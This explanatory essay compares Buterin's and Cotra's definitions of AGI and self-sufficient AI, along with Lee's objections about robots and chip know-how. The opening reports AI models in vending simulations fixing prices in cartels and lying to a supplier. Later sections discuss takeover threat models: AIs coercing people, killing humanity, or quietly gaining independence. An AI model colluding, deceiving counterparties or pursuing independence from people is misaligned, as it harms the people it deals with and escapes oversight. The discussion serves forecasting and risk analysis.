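A higher balance doesn't always mean better management, either. In the August competition, the models could email one another and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In Vending-Bench, it also lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor. The score includes any money made in these ways. A real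 shop that fixed prices would be breaking the law, and the fines could exceed the profit.

Petersson has suggested that large companies test an AI by letting it run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one and seeing where it fails. This would address the problem of demand, because the company already has customers, and its human managers would provide the comparison that Andon Market lacks. He guesses that AI is ready to run a vending machine business now, about two years away from running something like Walmart, and perhaps five years away in health care. In the shadow test, though, the AI would not deal with real suppliers or employees, so it would rarely face the consequences of its own earlier mistakes, which is the part of the job that Luna and Mona have handled worst.

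## Vitalik Buterin's test: could AI continue civilisation without us?

Luna and Mona have human help, including people who unpack the boxes and talk them out of cooking the eggs. In December 2024 Vitalik Buterin proposed a definition of AGI that excludes such help. He would call an AI an AGI if, given a robot body, it could carry on civilisation by itself after every human suddenly disappeared.

Buterin posted this on X in response to news about OpenAI, probably the 20 December announcement of its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, Chollet's test of abstract puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet still didn't think o3 was AGI, because it failed some very easy tasks.

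Buterin admitted that his definition would be very difficult to measure. He argued that it still captures the distinction many people feel between the AI they are used to, which is a tool that constantly needs human input, and AGI, which would be a self-sufficient form of life.

He drew the same contrast a few weeks later in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that people should use AI to build mechanical suits for human thought, not new forms of self-sustaining intelligent life. He argued that a suit keeps responding to its wearer, so it won't do anything catastrophic unless the wearer wants it to, while self-sustaining AI carries the greatest risk of getting out of control. His definition of AGI therefore describes the kind of AI he fears, unlike a definition based on puzzle-test scores.

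"Self-sufficient" is easy to read too loosely. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* describes a claim to have built an AI that earns its own resources, improves itself and replicates without human permission. Buterin replied, "Bro, this is wrong." An AI that pays its own server bills is only financially independent, because if people vanished, nobody would be left to take the money and repair the server.

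### A separate definition of superintelligence

In the same post, Buterin defined superintelligence as the point at which keeping humans in the loop no longer adds to productivity. His example was board games (in ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*) or chess (in Coinlive's translation), where he thinks AI reached this point only in the past decade. For years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, a good player working with a chess program could still beat the program alone, but today the player's input would only make the program play worse.

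Older definitions compare the AI with people instead. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that dominates all human intellectual activities in 1965, and Bostrom later described an intellect significantly superior to humanity in every practical domain. An AI could meet Bostrom's standard and still benefit from a human colleague's occasional good idea, in which case Buterin wouldn't call it superintelligent. Conversely, an AI only slightly better than people could make their help worthless if checking their suggestions took longer than doing without them.

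Suppose AI and people together make 100 cars a day in a factory, and the AI alone would make 60. If the rest of the economy is similar, civilisation could continue without people, so the AI meets Buterin's definition of AGI. It doesn't meet his definition of superintelligence, because people still add 40 cars a day. If the AI could make all 100 alone, it would meet both definitions, unless people were still necessary in rare emergencies.

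### What the robot body assumes

Buterin assumes the AI is given a body, so his test, unlike Cotra's, does not depend on the state of the robot industry. An AI with the right mental abilities would be an AGI even if nobody had yet built a decent robot.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* makes a similar assumption when it describes superintelligence as an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it were given control of labs and factories. The post gives an even chance that such an AI will follow AGI within ten years. Assumptions like these are useful because they separate what the software can do from how quickly companies can build machines.

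The result still depends on what kind of body we imagine the AI having. In a conversation with Cotra, published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and that a human body can work for decades. He doesn't think today's humanoid robots come close. An AI that could keep a power station running with bodies as good as ours might fail within a month if its bodies needed repairs every few days.

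The number of bodies matters too. English-language reports of Buterin's post put the AI in "a robot body", but they seem to be translated from Chinese, which usually doesn't distinguish one body from many. Any AI would fail with only one body, and so would any human. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions. The test also has to specify how many copies of the AI there are and where they run. If they run in a data centre, the test must provide the data centre too.

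The assumption also helps the AI less the longer the test lasts, because robots wear out. The AI might never have to build one in a year-long test, but over a century it would have to replace all of them, probably several times. So Buterin's test exempts the AI only from building the first generation of robots.

### One AI, four verdicts

Buterin's definition also doesn't specify what people leave behind or how long the AI must carry on. A hypothetical AI with 10 million good robot bodies shows how much this matters. On the day people vanish, all their machines work. The AI can repair or build nearly everything it uses, including the robots, but it can't make the advanced chips it runs on. It has 10 million of these chips in use and 5 million spares, and a tenth of those in use fail each year. It needs at least 2 million working chips to keep the mines, factories and power stations going.

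For the first five years, the spares cover the million failures a year. After that, the number of working chips in year *t* is

10 million × 0.9^(t − 5)

This gives 5.9 million chips in year 10. The number drops below 2 million shortly after year 20, and the AI can no longer keep everything running.

| What "continue civilisation" requires | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One year on existing stocks | Pass | The spares cover every failure |
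| Ten years on existing stocks, with repairs | Pass | 5.9 million chips still work |
| A century, making all its own replacements | Fail | It runs short of chips after about 20 years |
| Indefinite growth with new technology | Fail | It can't make chips or invent a substitute |

If the AI learned to make chips, it would pass the century-long test but might still fail the last one. Cotra writes that to keep growing over the long term, her self-sufficient AIs would have to find new sources of power and raw materials as the old ones ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms. All this would take new science, so an AI that knew everything people know today but never discovered anything could run the world for a hundred years and then get stuck.

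In the table, civilisation means only power and industry. If it also includes science, law and art, the same AI might fail even the one-year test. For example, it might run no experiments, make no music, and settle disputes between its copies by switching one of them off. A short test with a broad definition of civilisation can therefore be harder than a long test with a narrow one, so the four tests don't form a single scale of difficulty.

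In a later debate with Beff Jezos, a prominent supporter of making technological progress as fast as possible, Buterin said that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four, according to Coinlive. Readers need to choose a row of the table to forecast whether AGI will take four years or eight, but not to agree that eight would be safer.

### Unclear words

People who call Buterin's test vague could mean that its words are unclear, that nobody could ever observe the result, or that it depends on an unstated judgement about what is worth preserving. The four verdicts show that the words are unclear, since two people could accept Buterin's definition, agree on everything the AI can do, and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

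This is fairly easy to fix. Someone could specify ten million robots with hands as good as ours, all existing machinery in working order, and fifty years in which electricity output never falls below half its starting level. These numbers are arbitrary, but a more principled standard would require the AI to do as well as people would in its place. If ten million people, given the same machines and stocks, could keep industry going for only thirty years, it would be odd to require fifty from the AI. This standard also doesn't require a guarantee of indefinite survival, which nobody can give for humanity either.

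Buterin's defenders can also point out that other definitions have gaps. OpenAI's "most" leaves one, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that "human-level" does too. Cotra says that different people can easily read "virtually all" in "massively different ways". The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2025) looked for the most defensible version of AGI and settled on an economic one, but ended up rejecting it. That definition leaves out physical work, anything that nobody has worked out how to sell, and anything that is hard to define as a task.

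That is a good reply to anyone who rejects Buterin's test in favour of one of these, but it doesn't make the test any clearer. Once somebody decides that "most" means 60% of wages, researchers can start testing an AI on the jobs that people do for those wages, but they still can't run Buterin's test even after somebody decides on ten million robots and fifty years.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner objects to the word "AGI" itself. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and AI that could run civilisation without humans is only one of them. She would rather name the particular milestone, and self-sufficient AI is among the alternatives she lists. Her argument therefore counts against calling Buterin's milestone "AGI", but not against using such a milestone.

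The complaint about unclear words therefore applies to the definition as Buterin posted it, but not to every version of the idea. Anyone using the test can avoid the problem by stating which version they mean.

### Nobody left to watch

Buterin's test can't be run, because it would require removing all humans, which would leave nobody to record the result. But we accept many claims about things that will never happen. An engineer, for example, can have good reason to say that a dam would survive a flood twice as large as any on record, based on tests of the concrete and a model of the forces. Similarly, researchers could get some evidence about Buterin's test by keeping people out of a highly automated factory for a year, letting parts wear out, and seeing whether the AI can make new ones.

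Evidence of failure is much easier to get than evidence of success. If an AI in good robot bodies can't make a working chip after years of trying, with a complete factory and all the manuals, it will fail the century-long test unless it can find some way to do without new chips. To show that an AI would pass, researchers would have to rule out failure at every indispensable job, including any that nobody had thought to list. No trial could fully confirm that an AI would continue *indefinitely*, because AIs that had done well for a thousand years without people might still fail the year after.

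One could answer that a definition doesn't have to provide a way to measure AGI. Buterin seems to agree, since he offered his while admitting that it was very hard to measure. It does draw attention to useful questions, such as who would repair the grid and who would make the next generation of chips, and we can't learn anything about either from o3's 87.5% on a puzzle test.

Toner's argument partly supports this reply. She thinks a fuzzy concept is harmless if it points listeners in roughly the right direction, and that "AGI" did this well when every version of it was far away. In her view, it stopped working once AI had met some people's definitions but not others'. Buterin's milestone still seems distant enough to be useful in this way. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AIs clearly lacked the abilities they would need to survive and grow without people. But she expects an ambiguous period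 when robots do most of the work and it isn't clear how replaceable the few remaining humans are. People will need a more exact test during that period, because the original wording will be least able to settle the matter then.

A contract or a law needs an exact test from the start. If Microsoft and OpenAI had put Buterin's definition into their agreement, their expert panel would have had to decide whether civilisation would survive an event that nobody could stage. The lack of any direct observation is a decisive objection to using the definition in this way. The question is still worth asking when thinking about where AI is heading, though the same lack is a good reason to be unsure of the answer.

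### Whose civilisation?

Suppose robots run the mines and power stations, AIs prove theorems and write symphonies for one another, and no human is alive. Two people could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether civilisation has continued. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a survey of opinions about AI risk, includes the view that a civilisation spread over several planets would continue even if biological humans died out, and that future generations might be people, machines or a mixture. Someone else might say that civilisation is a way for people to live together, so it cannot continue without them.

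*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) describes a "von Neumann's Ark", an AI that would preserve civilisation if humanity died out. It would have to act on its own, get energy, handle physical objects, and repair and copy itself. It might also clone humans from stored DNA, which would divide these two people further. The first could say that civilisation had continued all along, and the second that it had stopped and then restarted when the clones grew up. No experiment could settle this, because they agree about what the AI did.

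More detail about robots and spare parts won't help here. One could drop the word "civilisation" and require only that the AI keep its own machinery running. Cotra does roughly this, requiring AIs to survive and multiply but not to produce art. That makes the definition less dependent on anyone's values, but it also changes what is being defined. An AI that spent a thousand years covering the continents with data centres would pass, although few people would say it had continued our civilisation.

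Which version is better depends on the purpose of the test. Buterin is worried about losing control of AI. People have some control over an AI that needs them to run its power stations, because they can stop running them. They lose that control once the AI can run the stations itself, whether or not it can also write operas. For his purpose, then, the test could cover only power and industry instead of "civilisation", and little would be lost. For someone who wants to know whether machines could be worthy successors to humanity, the operas may matter more than the power stations. That person would first have to decide what about our civilisation is worth continuing, which a definition of AGI can't settle.

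## Ajeya Cotra's self-sufficient AI and Timothy B. Lee's objections

In *Self-sufficient AI*, published on 5 January 2026, Cotra proposed a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone to replace "AGI". Such a population consists of AI systems together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they depend on. If every human suddenly died, the AIs could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely. A population that did nothing but cover the continents with data centres could still meet this definition.

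Cotra notes the similarity to Buterin's test, but her milestone is harder to reach. The AIs have to multiply, so a population that kept its power stations running for a thousand years without growing would not qualify. They also aren't given robot bodies, as they are in Buterin's test, so an AI that knew how to run every mine on Earth but had no robots would probably fail unless it found a clever way to build them in time.

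Cotra uses "indefinitely" to mean up to hard physical limits, and she expects growth on that scale to involve colonising space. Readers who think that's impossible can imagine the AIs filling the Earth instead. Her own forecast uses a lower standard, which is the better one to keep in mind when reading her dates. She thinks that if everyone died of a plague in early 2036, the AIs could "probably keep living, growing, and evolving for centuries".

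### What the AIs would have to keep going

Cotra calls everything needed to make and run AI the "AI production stack". Electricity is the most urgent part, since a data centre can't run for long without it. Robots would have to maintain the generators, power lines and buildings that house the chips, and replace them as they wore out. Cotra compares this to the way our bodies constantly repair themselves.

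At first, the AIs could multiply without building anything. They could train smaller models to imitate them, or make their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those improvements ran out, more copies would need more hardware. The AIs would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and build data centres and power plants to run the finished chips. The robots doing this work would also need metal, motors and spare parts.

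It is hard to say where the stack ends. When Cotra and Lee debated the milestone in the magazine Asterisk in June 2026, the moderator, Clara Collier, asked how anyone could separate chips and energy from the rest of the economy. A lithography machine needs lenses, the lens maker needs special glass and polishing equipment, and the companies that supply those have suppliers too. AIs could do without restaurants, schools and nearly all farms, but they would still need a great deal of heavy industry.

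To keep growing for centuries, the AIs would also need new resources and new science, and Cotra expects that their hardware would eventually be unrecognisable to us. It might consist of microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

### Why not just say "AGI"?

Cotra was responding to Dean Ball, who thought that Claude Opus 4.5 was more or less AGI, or that it at least satisfied the definition in OpenAI's charter. She disagreed, because the model couldn't manage a profitable vending machine and lagged behind people at learning on the job. But she didn't find the argument very interesting. AI companies have certainly built things that are "pretty general and pretty intelligent", so people will always be tempted to weaken the definition of "AGI" until some existing product qualifies. It is much harder to argue that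 a chatbot is already self-sufficient, since it would have to do things like mine its own quartz.

Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world, and self-sufficiency bears directly on the worst case, in which AI kills everyone. AIs that killed every human before they were self-sufficient "would be taking themselves down with us". This reasoning covers only AIs that want to survive and understand their own situation. An AI that misjudged how long its power supply would last, or didn't care what happened afterwards, could still kill everyone too early. So AI may be able to destroy humanity before it reaches Cotra's milestone, which marks when it could survive without humans.

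Cotra counts the dependence on deployment as an advantage because it reveals disagreements about how quickly AI will be deployed. She expects only a short delay between AI being able to run its own production and doing so, because AI companies don't face the rules that apply to, say, hospitals, already automate as much of their own research as they can, and could take over parts of the supply chain that lagged behind. If the definition covered only what AI is able to do, someone who expects a much longer delay might give the same date as her, and neither would notice the disagreement.

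### Ten years or fifty

In the Asterisk debate, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years, and said it could well come sooner. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

They disagree less about software than these numbers suggest. According to Cotra, Lee had written on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. He doubts that there will be enough good robot bodies for it. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a first robot with all the relevant abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. On that estimate, even if someone built the first robot tomorrow, scaling up would take at least the ten years in Cotra's forecast.

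Lee bases this on machines he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots made by Starship were delivering lunches, and wrote that they seemed on the verge of spreading everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects thin profit margins and repair costs. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built household and factory robots, describes a similar delay with cars in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway. In 2026 Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

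Cotra's forecast depends on progress that Starship's lunch-delivery robots did not benefit from. In Planned Obsolescence, she describes AI overtaking people at AI research first. The resulting AIs could probably learn new skills, such as operating robots or making chips, from far less data than today's systems need. Running their own production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. If she is right about the learning, Starship's history is a poor guide to the next ten years, although somebody would still have to build the machines.

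Cotra thinks that very intelligent AIs could also become self-sufficient by directing people and robots in laboratory research to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could take decades. He points out that we can build aeroplanes but still can't build a bird that flies as efficiently as a real one and lands on a branch. Because of this other possible route, poor humanoid robots would count against only part of Cotra's forecast.

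### Bad bodies or bad brains?

Cotra asked Lee whether humanoid robots aren't very useful yet because of their bodies or their brains. She suspects the problem is their brains, while Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too, especially the hands.

The best-known case for Lee's view is Brooks's essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, which came up in the debate. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In one experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. When researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled and needed about four times as long. Companies such as Tesla and Figure train their robots largely on videos of people at work, and Brooks argues that a video leaves out everything the hand feels. He also writes that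 nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. He puts the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away.

Brooks illustrated his argument with fifteen everyday tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson had proposed as a "Humanoid Olympics". According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson posted the challenge believing that home robots were 15 years away. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had tried tasks such as spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and putting a key in a lock. Holson had chosen some of the tasks because he thought they needed a sense of touch or many-fingered hands. The robots managed with cameras and simple pincer grippers, and Holson wrote, "I was wrong on all those counts," as Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops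 new Helix 02 brain* reports.

This weakens the claim that such jobs require touch. It does less to answer Brooks's other objection, that robots in impressive videos can't generalise beyond the task they are doing, because Physical Intelligence had given its model extra training on the tasks. Robots in a power station would keep facing jobs that nobody had trained them for.

Having a person control a robot remotely can help show whether its hardware or its AI is the limitation. If the person can do the job through the robot's hands, the hands are good enough and the limitation is the AI. The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing came close to this test. Teams had five minutes for each of eight tasks, which included picking up beans with tweezers, weighing 20 grams of powder to within half a gram, and connecting cables. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports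 that qualifying was much harder for autonomous robots than for human-controlled ones, even though the scoring gave autonomous runs double weight. This supports Cotra, at least for short tasks.

Robot hands still need much improvement. *MIDAS Hand* (2026), which presents a low-cost robot hand with touch sensors, notes that it is difficult to fit dense touch sensing into a compact, cheap hand. In May 2026 the roboticist Ken Goldberg said in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that humanoids couldn't tie a shoe or chop vegetables. He was describing a debate at a robotics conference, where 80% of about 3,000 people initially voted against the idea that humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050, and 90% did by the end. Goldberg credits the change to an argument that past inventions had hardly affected unemployment, so the first vote is probably the better guide to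 what roboticists think of the machines. Even that vote was about most workers in the whole economy, many of whom do jobs that AIs without people wouldn't need.

### Counting the robots

Cotra also wanted to see a graph of how many humanoid robots companies are making, and that number is rising fast. The firm Counterpoint Research estimated about 16,000 installations in 2025, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and projected over 50,000 for the whole year. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter.

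If this growth continued, numbers alone would not rule out Cotra's forecast. The table starts from two projections for 2026 and applies a constant growth rate to each.

| Growth in yearly shipments | Shipped in 2035 | Total, 2026 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year, from 50,000 | 0.5 million | 2 million |
| 70% a year, from 60,000 | 7 million | 17 million |
| Doubling every year, from 50,000 | 26 million | 51 million |

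The middle row extends a forecast, reported by TechNode (2026), of 60,000 robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. Growth at that rate would supply the millions of robots that Cotra thinks an AI civilisation needs, if the robots were good enough and lasted. Reaching 100 million, the lower of Lee's figures, would take until the end of 2036 even if shipments doubled every year.

Most of the robots currently work outside factories and warehouses. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went into entertainment, education, research and collecting training data, and another 19% guided visitors and shoppers. Only 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into logistics, as Yang reported in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (2026), so factories and warehouses received about 4,000 robots in six months. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according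 to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). TechNode's report puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, but that category may include shows and shop guides.

For comparison, China made 556,000 ordinary industrial robots and 12,800 humanoids in 2025, according to MERICS, a research institute that studies China. The founder of UBTech, a leading humanoid maker, said that humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people. The AIs could make up for that by using twice as many robots, so the tasks that robots can't do at all are a bigger obstacle to self-sufficiency.

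Company plans are a poor guide to how soon this will change. In January 2025 Elon Musk said that Tesla planned to build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and that several thousand would be doing useful things by year's end. A year later he admitted that none were doing useful work in Tesla's factories (Electrek, 2026). By October 2026 Tesla had begun "early production" on a line that could eventually make a million robots a year, though Musk expected reaching that rate to take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). The warehouse company GXO has a more modest plan to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

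Lee said that a rapid increase in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have grown rapidly by most standards. But he was picturing cheap, reliable robots that take over a growing share of the work, and robots that greet park visitors aren't much evidence of that. Cotra can fairly reply that the same factories could make more useful robots once the software improves.

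### Robots that wear out

Lee worries about robots' durability as much as their dexterity. He describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Even a robot that can use a screwdriver well won't pay for itself if its elbow motor wears out every week.

Wear matters even more when there are no people. Suppose each repair takes 100 hours of robot labour, including making and delivering the parts. If the robots run for 2,000 hours between breakdowns, they spend 5% of their labour on repairs. If they run for 200 hours, they spend half. At 100 hours, repairs take up all their labour, leaving none for mining quartz or mending power lines. A company with human mechanics could still use such robots if it were willing to pay for the repairs, but AIs on their own could not survive by relying on them.

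Shipment figures don't measure how long the robots last, so the fast growth in numbers doesn't show that this problem is solved. As a partial solution, Lee himself suggests that very cheap and reliable robots could do most tasks even with bad hands, perhaps after somebody redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. AIs that built their own factories could design every machine for the hands they had.

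### What chip workers know

Lee asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a fault, and they have never written much of this knowledge down. If other people would struggle to recover it, AIs might too.

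Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this work well before any such disaster, because automating it is profitable. She added that AIs may become such good learners that they can read the textbooks, "do it badly at first" and improve by trial and error.

Lee's thought experiment explains well why AI isn't self-sufficient today. It is weaker evidence about 2036, because Cotra expects AI to have been working in the chip factories for some time by then. AIs that had worked there for five years would also have much of the know-how. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether chip makers will give AI those jobs and whether AI can learn them.

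Lee wasn't sure chip makers would gain much. He assumed they had already automated most routine tasks and kept people on mainly to fix machines, so saving those people's wages wouldn't be worth much if the factory ran no faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from opening more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, and suggested that the main obstacle to building them in America might be transferring the tacit knowledge.

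That suggestion supports Cotra's argument about incentives, because know-how that limits the world's supply of chips is worth far more than a few thousand salaries. But it doesn't show that AI can acquire the know-how. Patwardhan and colleagues left work that requires a lot of tacit knowledge out of GDPval, so high scores on that test are no evidence either way. Both forecasts rest partly on guesses about what happens inside a chip factory. Lee said he didn't know enough about the industry to have a strong view, and Cotra wanted somebody to find out how automated TSMC is.

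### The last 1%

Lee expects specialised machines to remain cheaper than humanoids for most jobs. A robot bolted to the factory floor can do nearly all of a job if a person sets the box of parts next to it. Companies would then automate 95% to 99% of the work, hire people for the rest and expand. Driverless taxis already work a little like this. According to Brooks, Waymo relies on remote staff who can guide a car when its software can't handle a situation, and on gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open.

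Whether anyone automates the last 1% depends on how much the leftover tasks have in common. Suppose one factory still pays a worker $50,000 a year for an odd job, and developing a machine to do it would cost $10 million. Ignoring running costs, the factory would need 200 years to recover the development cost. If 5,000 factories had the same job, together they would save $250 million a year and recover the development cost in about two weeks. Lee thinks of the leftover tasks as scattered and varied, such as replacing cables on telephone poles, squeezing through crawl spaces, or dealing with whatever has gone wrong at one mine in Chile. In that case, few of them would justify developing a machine.

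Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will solve this, and she gave the same answer to Collier's question about all the obscure suppliers. One robot that could learn thousands of odd jobs would spread its development cost over all of them. She compares this to software. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess with separate programs, but coding, conversation and essay writing arrived together when companies trained models on a very wide range of text. The comparison is encouraging, but those companies already had the text, and nobody has a similar record of what hands feel.

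Fast growth would also make automating the last 1% more valuable. If an industry needs a million people for it and doubles in size ten times, it will need about a billion. Companies would run out of workers long before then and would pay a lot for a machine that could replace those workers. In a slowly growing economy, they could keep hiring people for centuries. Companies earn nothing extra from a factory's ability to keep running if humans died out, so if self-sufficiency comes, it will be a side effect of saving labour.

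### Is the milestone too demanding?

No individual human could reach Cotra's milestone. A brilliant engineer alone on Earth could not make an advanced computer chip or reproduce, and nobody thinks that makes engineers unintelligent. The natural reply is that Cotra is describing a population, so the fair comparison is with humanity, which has sustained itself for a very long time. The standard is fair on that reading, but reaching the milestone would be little evidence of what any single AI can do, because each member of a self-sufficient population might know only one trade.

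Self-sufficiency isn't generally a good sign of intelligence, since bacteria copy themselves without human help. AIs need great ability to do the same mainly because they run on chips, which are among the hardest things in the world to make. A population of AIs that ran on simpler hardware could manage with less ability. This objection rules out using the milestone to measure how intelligent a system is. Hendrycks and colleagues want a definition of AGI to provide such a measure, but Cotra didn't offer hers for that purpose.

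The objection that Cotra ties intelligence to robotics has a similar answer. If governments banned humanoid robots for twenty years, the AIs in data centres would be no less clever, but self-sufficiency would probably come later. Anyone who uses "AGI" to mean a level of mental ability should find it unacceptable for the ban to delay AGI, and might prefer Buterin's test, which gives the AIs their first robot bodies. Someone who wants to know when AI could survive without us should want the later date, because the ban would have delayed that ability.

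AI could also transform the economy long before it could do without people. In Lee's forecast, companies that automated 99% of their work and kept expanding would change the world decades before his median date for self-sufficient AI. A government that waited for such AI before planning for unemployment would be too late. Cotra agrees that self-sufficient AI is "a pretty late milestone". The objection therefore succeeds against using it to date AI's economic effects, but she doesn't defend that use.

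Cotra also thinks that AIs could take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical work for them, because AIs could manipulate or coerce those people. Human dictators depend on other people's labour too. A takeover could therefore become possible before AIs reach her milestone, which is closer to the point when they could kill everyone and carry on, a narrower danger.

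Self-sufficiency would come much too late as a trigger for a law, because the AI industry would by then no longer need people to run it. Cotra writes that we "certainly shouldn't wait" until then to keep AI under control, and she expects weaker milestones, such as how many people AI still needs, to be more useful for policy. The self-sufficiency milestone can still help people decide what to look for now. An AI that tried to seize power this year would have to reduce its dependence on us step by step, and she suggests watching for signs of those steps.

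## What would happen to AI if humans disappeared

Buterin's test and Cotra's milestone both depend on what AI would do if people disappeared. Today's AI would probably stop within days, because people keep its electricity on. Some people expect future AI to fail almost as quickly, while others think a single working machine could eventually rebuild industry. Much of this disagreement is about how much computing power the AI would need.

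### Power, spare parts and chips

In the essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, AI Impacts, the group behind the expert surveys, describes what AI depends on. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had compared losing a conflict with a much more capable AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The essay responds that both sides can lose a conflict.

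The essay traces the AI's dependence on people from power plants to the plants' spare parts and then to chip making, which Cotra's production stack also covers. It puts the life of the AI's chips at about five to seven years, so an AI that somehow kept its electricity on would have years to learn to make new ones.

The essay accepts that a very capable AI might work all this out, but argues that it couldn't be confident without practice and would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't be enough, since most people have such hands and still can't make a chip. Practising would also expose the AI, because people would find it much easier to notice an AI making semiconductors than one lying about its goals.

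That last argument seems the weakest. A secret chip factory would cause alarm, but if Cotra is right, chip makers will openly give AI this work because it is profitable, and the AI will get its practice with everyone's approval. A reader commenting below the essay complains more broadly that it overstates the AI's difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's point of view.

Like Cotra, the essay concludes that an AI would risk destroying itself if it killed everyone too early. It adds that an AI without long-term goals might not care about this, but would also have less reason to seek control. The Sociable, summarising a RAND report, lists the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers" among four things AI would need to pose a true extinction threat. An AI that did not care about its own future might need that ability only for a while.

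### How long the electricity would last

A grid stores little electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. When the frequency or voltage moves too far from normal, power plants disconnect to prevent damage, which can cause others to disconnect. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power within seconds, although their control rooms were fully staffed, and engineers took until the next morning to restore most of it.

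With nobody at work, coal plants would stop once the coal within reach of their conveyors ran out. Gas plants could run only while the pipelines kept their pressure, and nuclear reactors would shut down automatically when something went wrong. Hydroelectric dams and solar farms need no fuel deliveries, but most solar farms can only feed a grid that is already running. A reasonable guess is therefore that most large grids would last a few days, although a small one supplied by a dam might last much longer. Data centres have emergency diesel generators, typically with enough fuel for a few days at most.

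Most grid equipment would still be in good condition after the power failed, but restarting it would be difficult. Engineers restart a grid with "black start" plants, which can start without outside power, and then reconnect other plants, power lines and customers a few at a time. An AI that runs on grid electricity would have to do this through robots before its backup generators ran out of diesel, though an AI with its own power supply would have no such deadline.

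### One chip and a solar panel

In *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) expects that almost as soon as AGI exists, it will be able to survive indefinitely without humans. He uses "AGI" to mean an AI that could write a business plan, found a company and bring its revenue to $1 billion a year, all without human help. He thinks that large language models will never manage this, and that the AI that does will use a learning algorithm more like the brain's. He guesses that such an AI, as capable and as fast as a person, could run on a single gaming graphics chip (GPU). If so, existing chips could run hundreds of millions of them.

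In the comments on the post, a reader objected that robots, chips and solar cells depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone is gone, but one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann is running on a solar-powered chip and controls two robots. The robots search houses and data centres for more chips and panels. Each chip can run another copy of the AI, and the robots can repair each other and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels can last thirty years, and Byrnes thinks chips can last for decades if the AI looks after them. He points out that clumsy robots built by students for $20,000 can already cook a meal.

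The reader answered that the grid would fail within days, citing two Reddit threads. That estimate is about right for most grids, but Byrnes had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. The reader had missed this, and then agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly. The reader had been thinking of an AI that fills a data centre and stops when the grid fails, while Byrnes meant one that fits on a desk.

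### What the answer depends on

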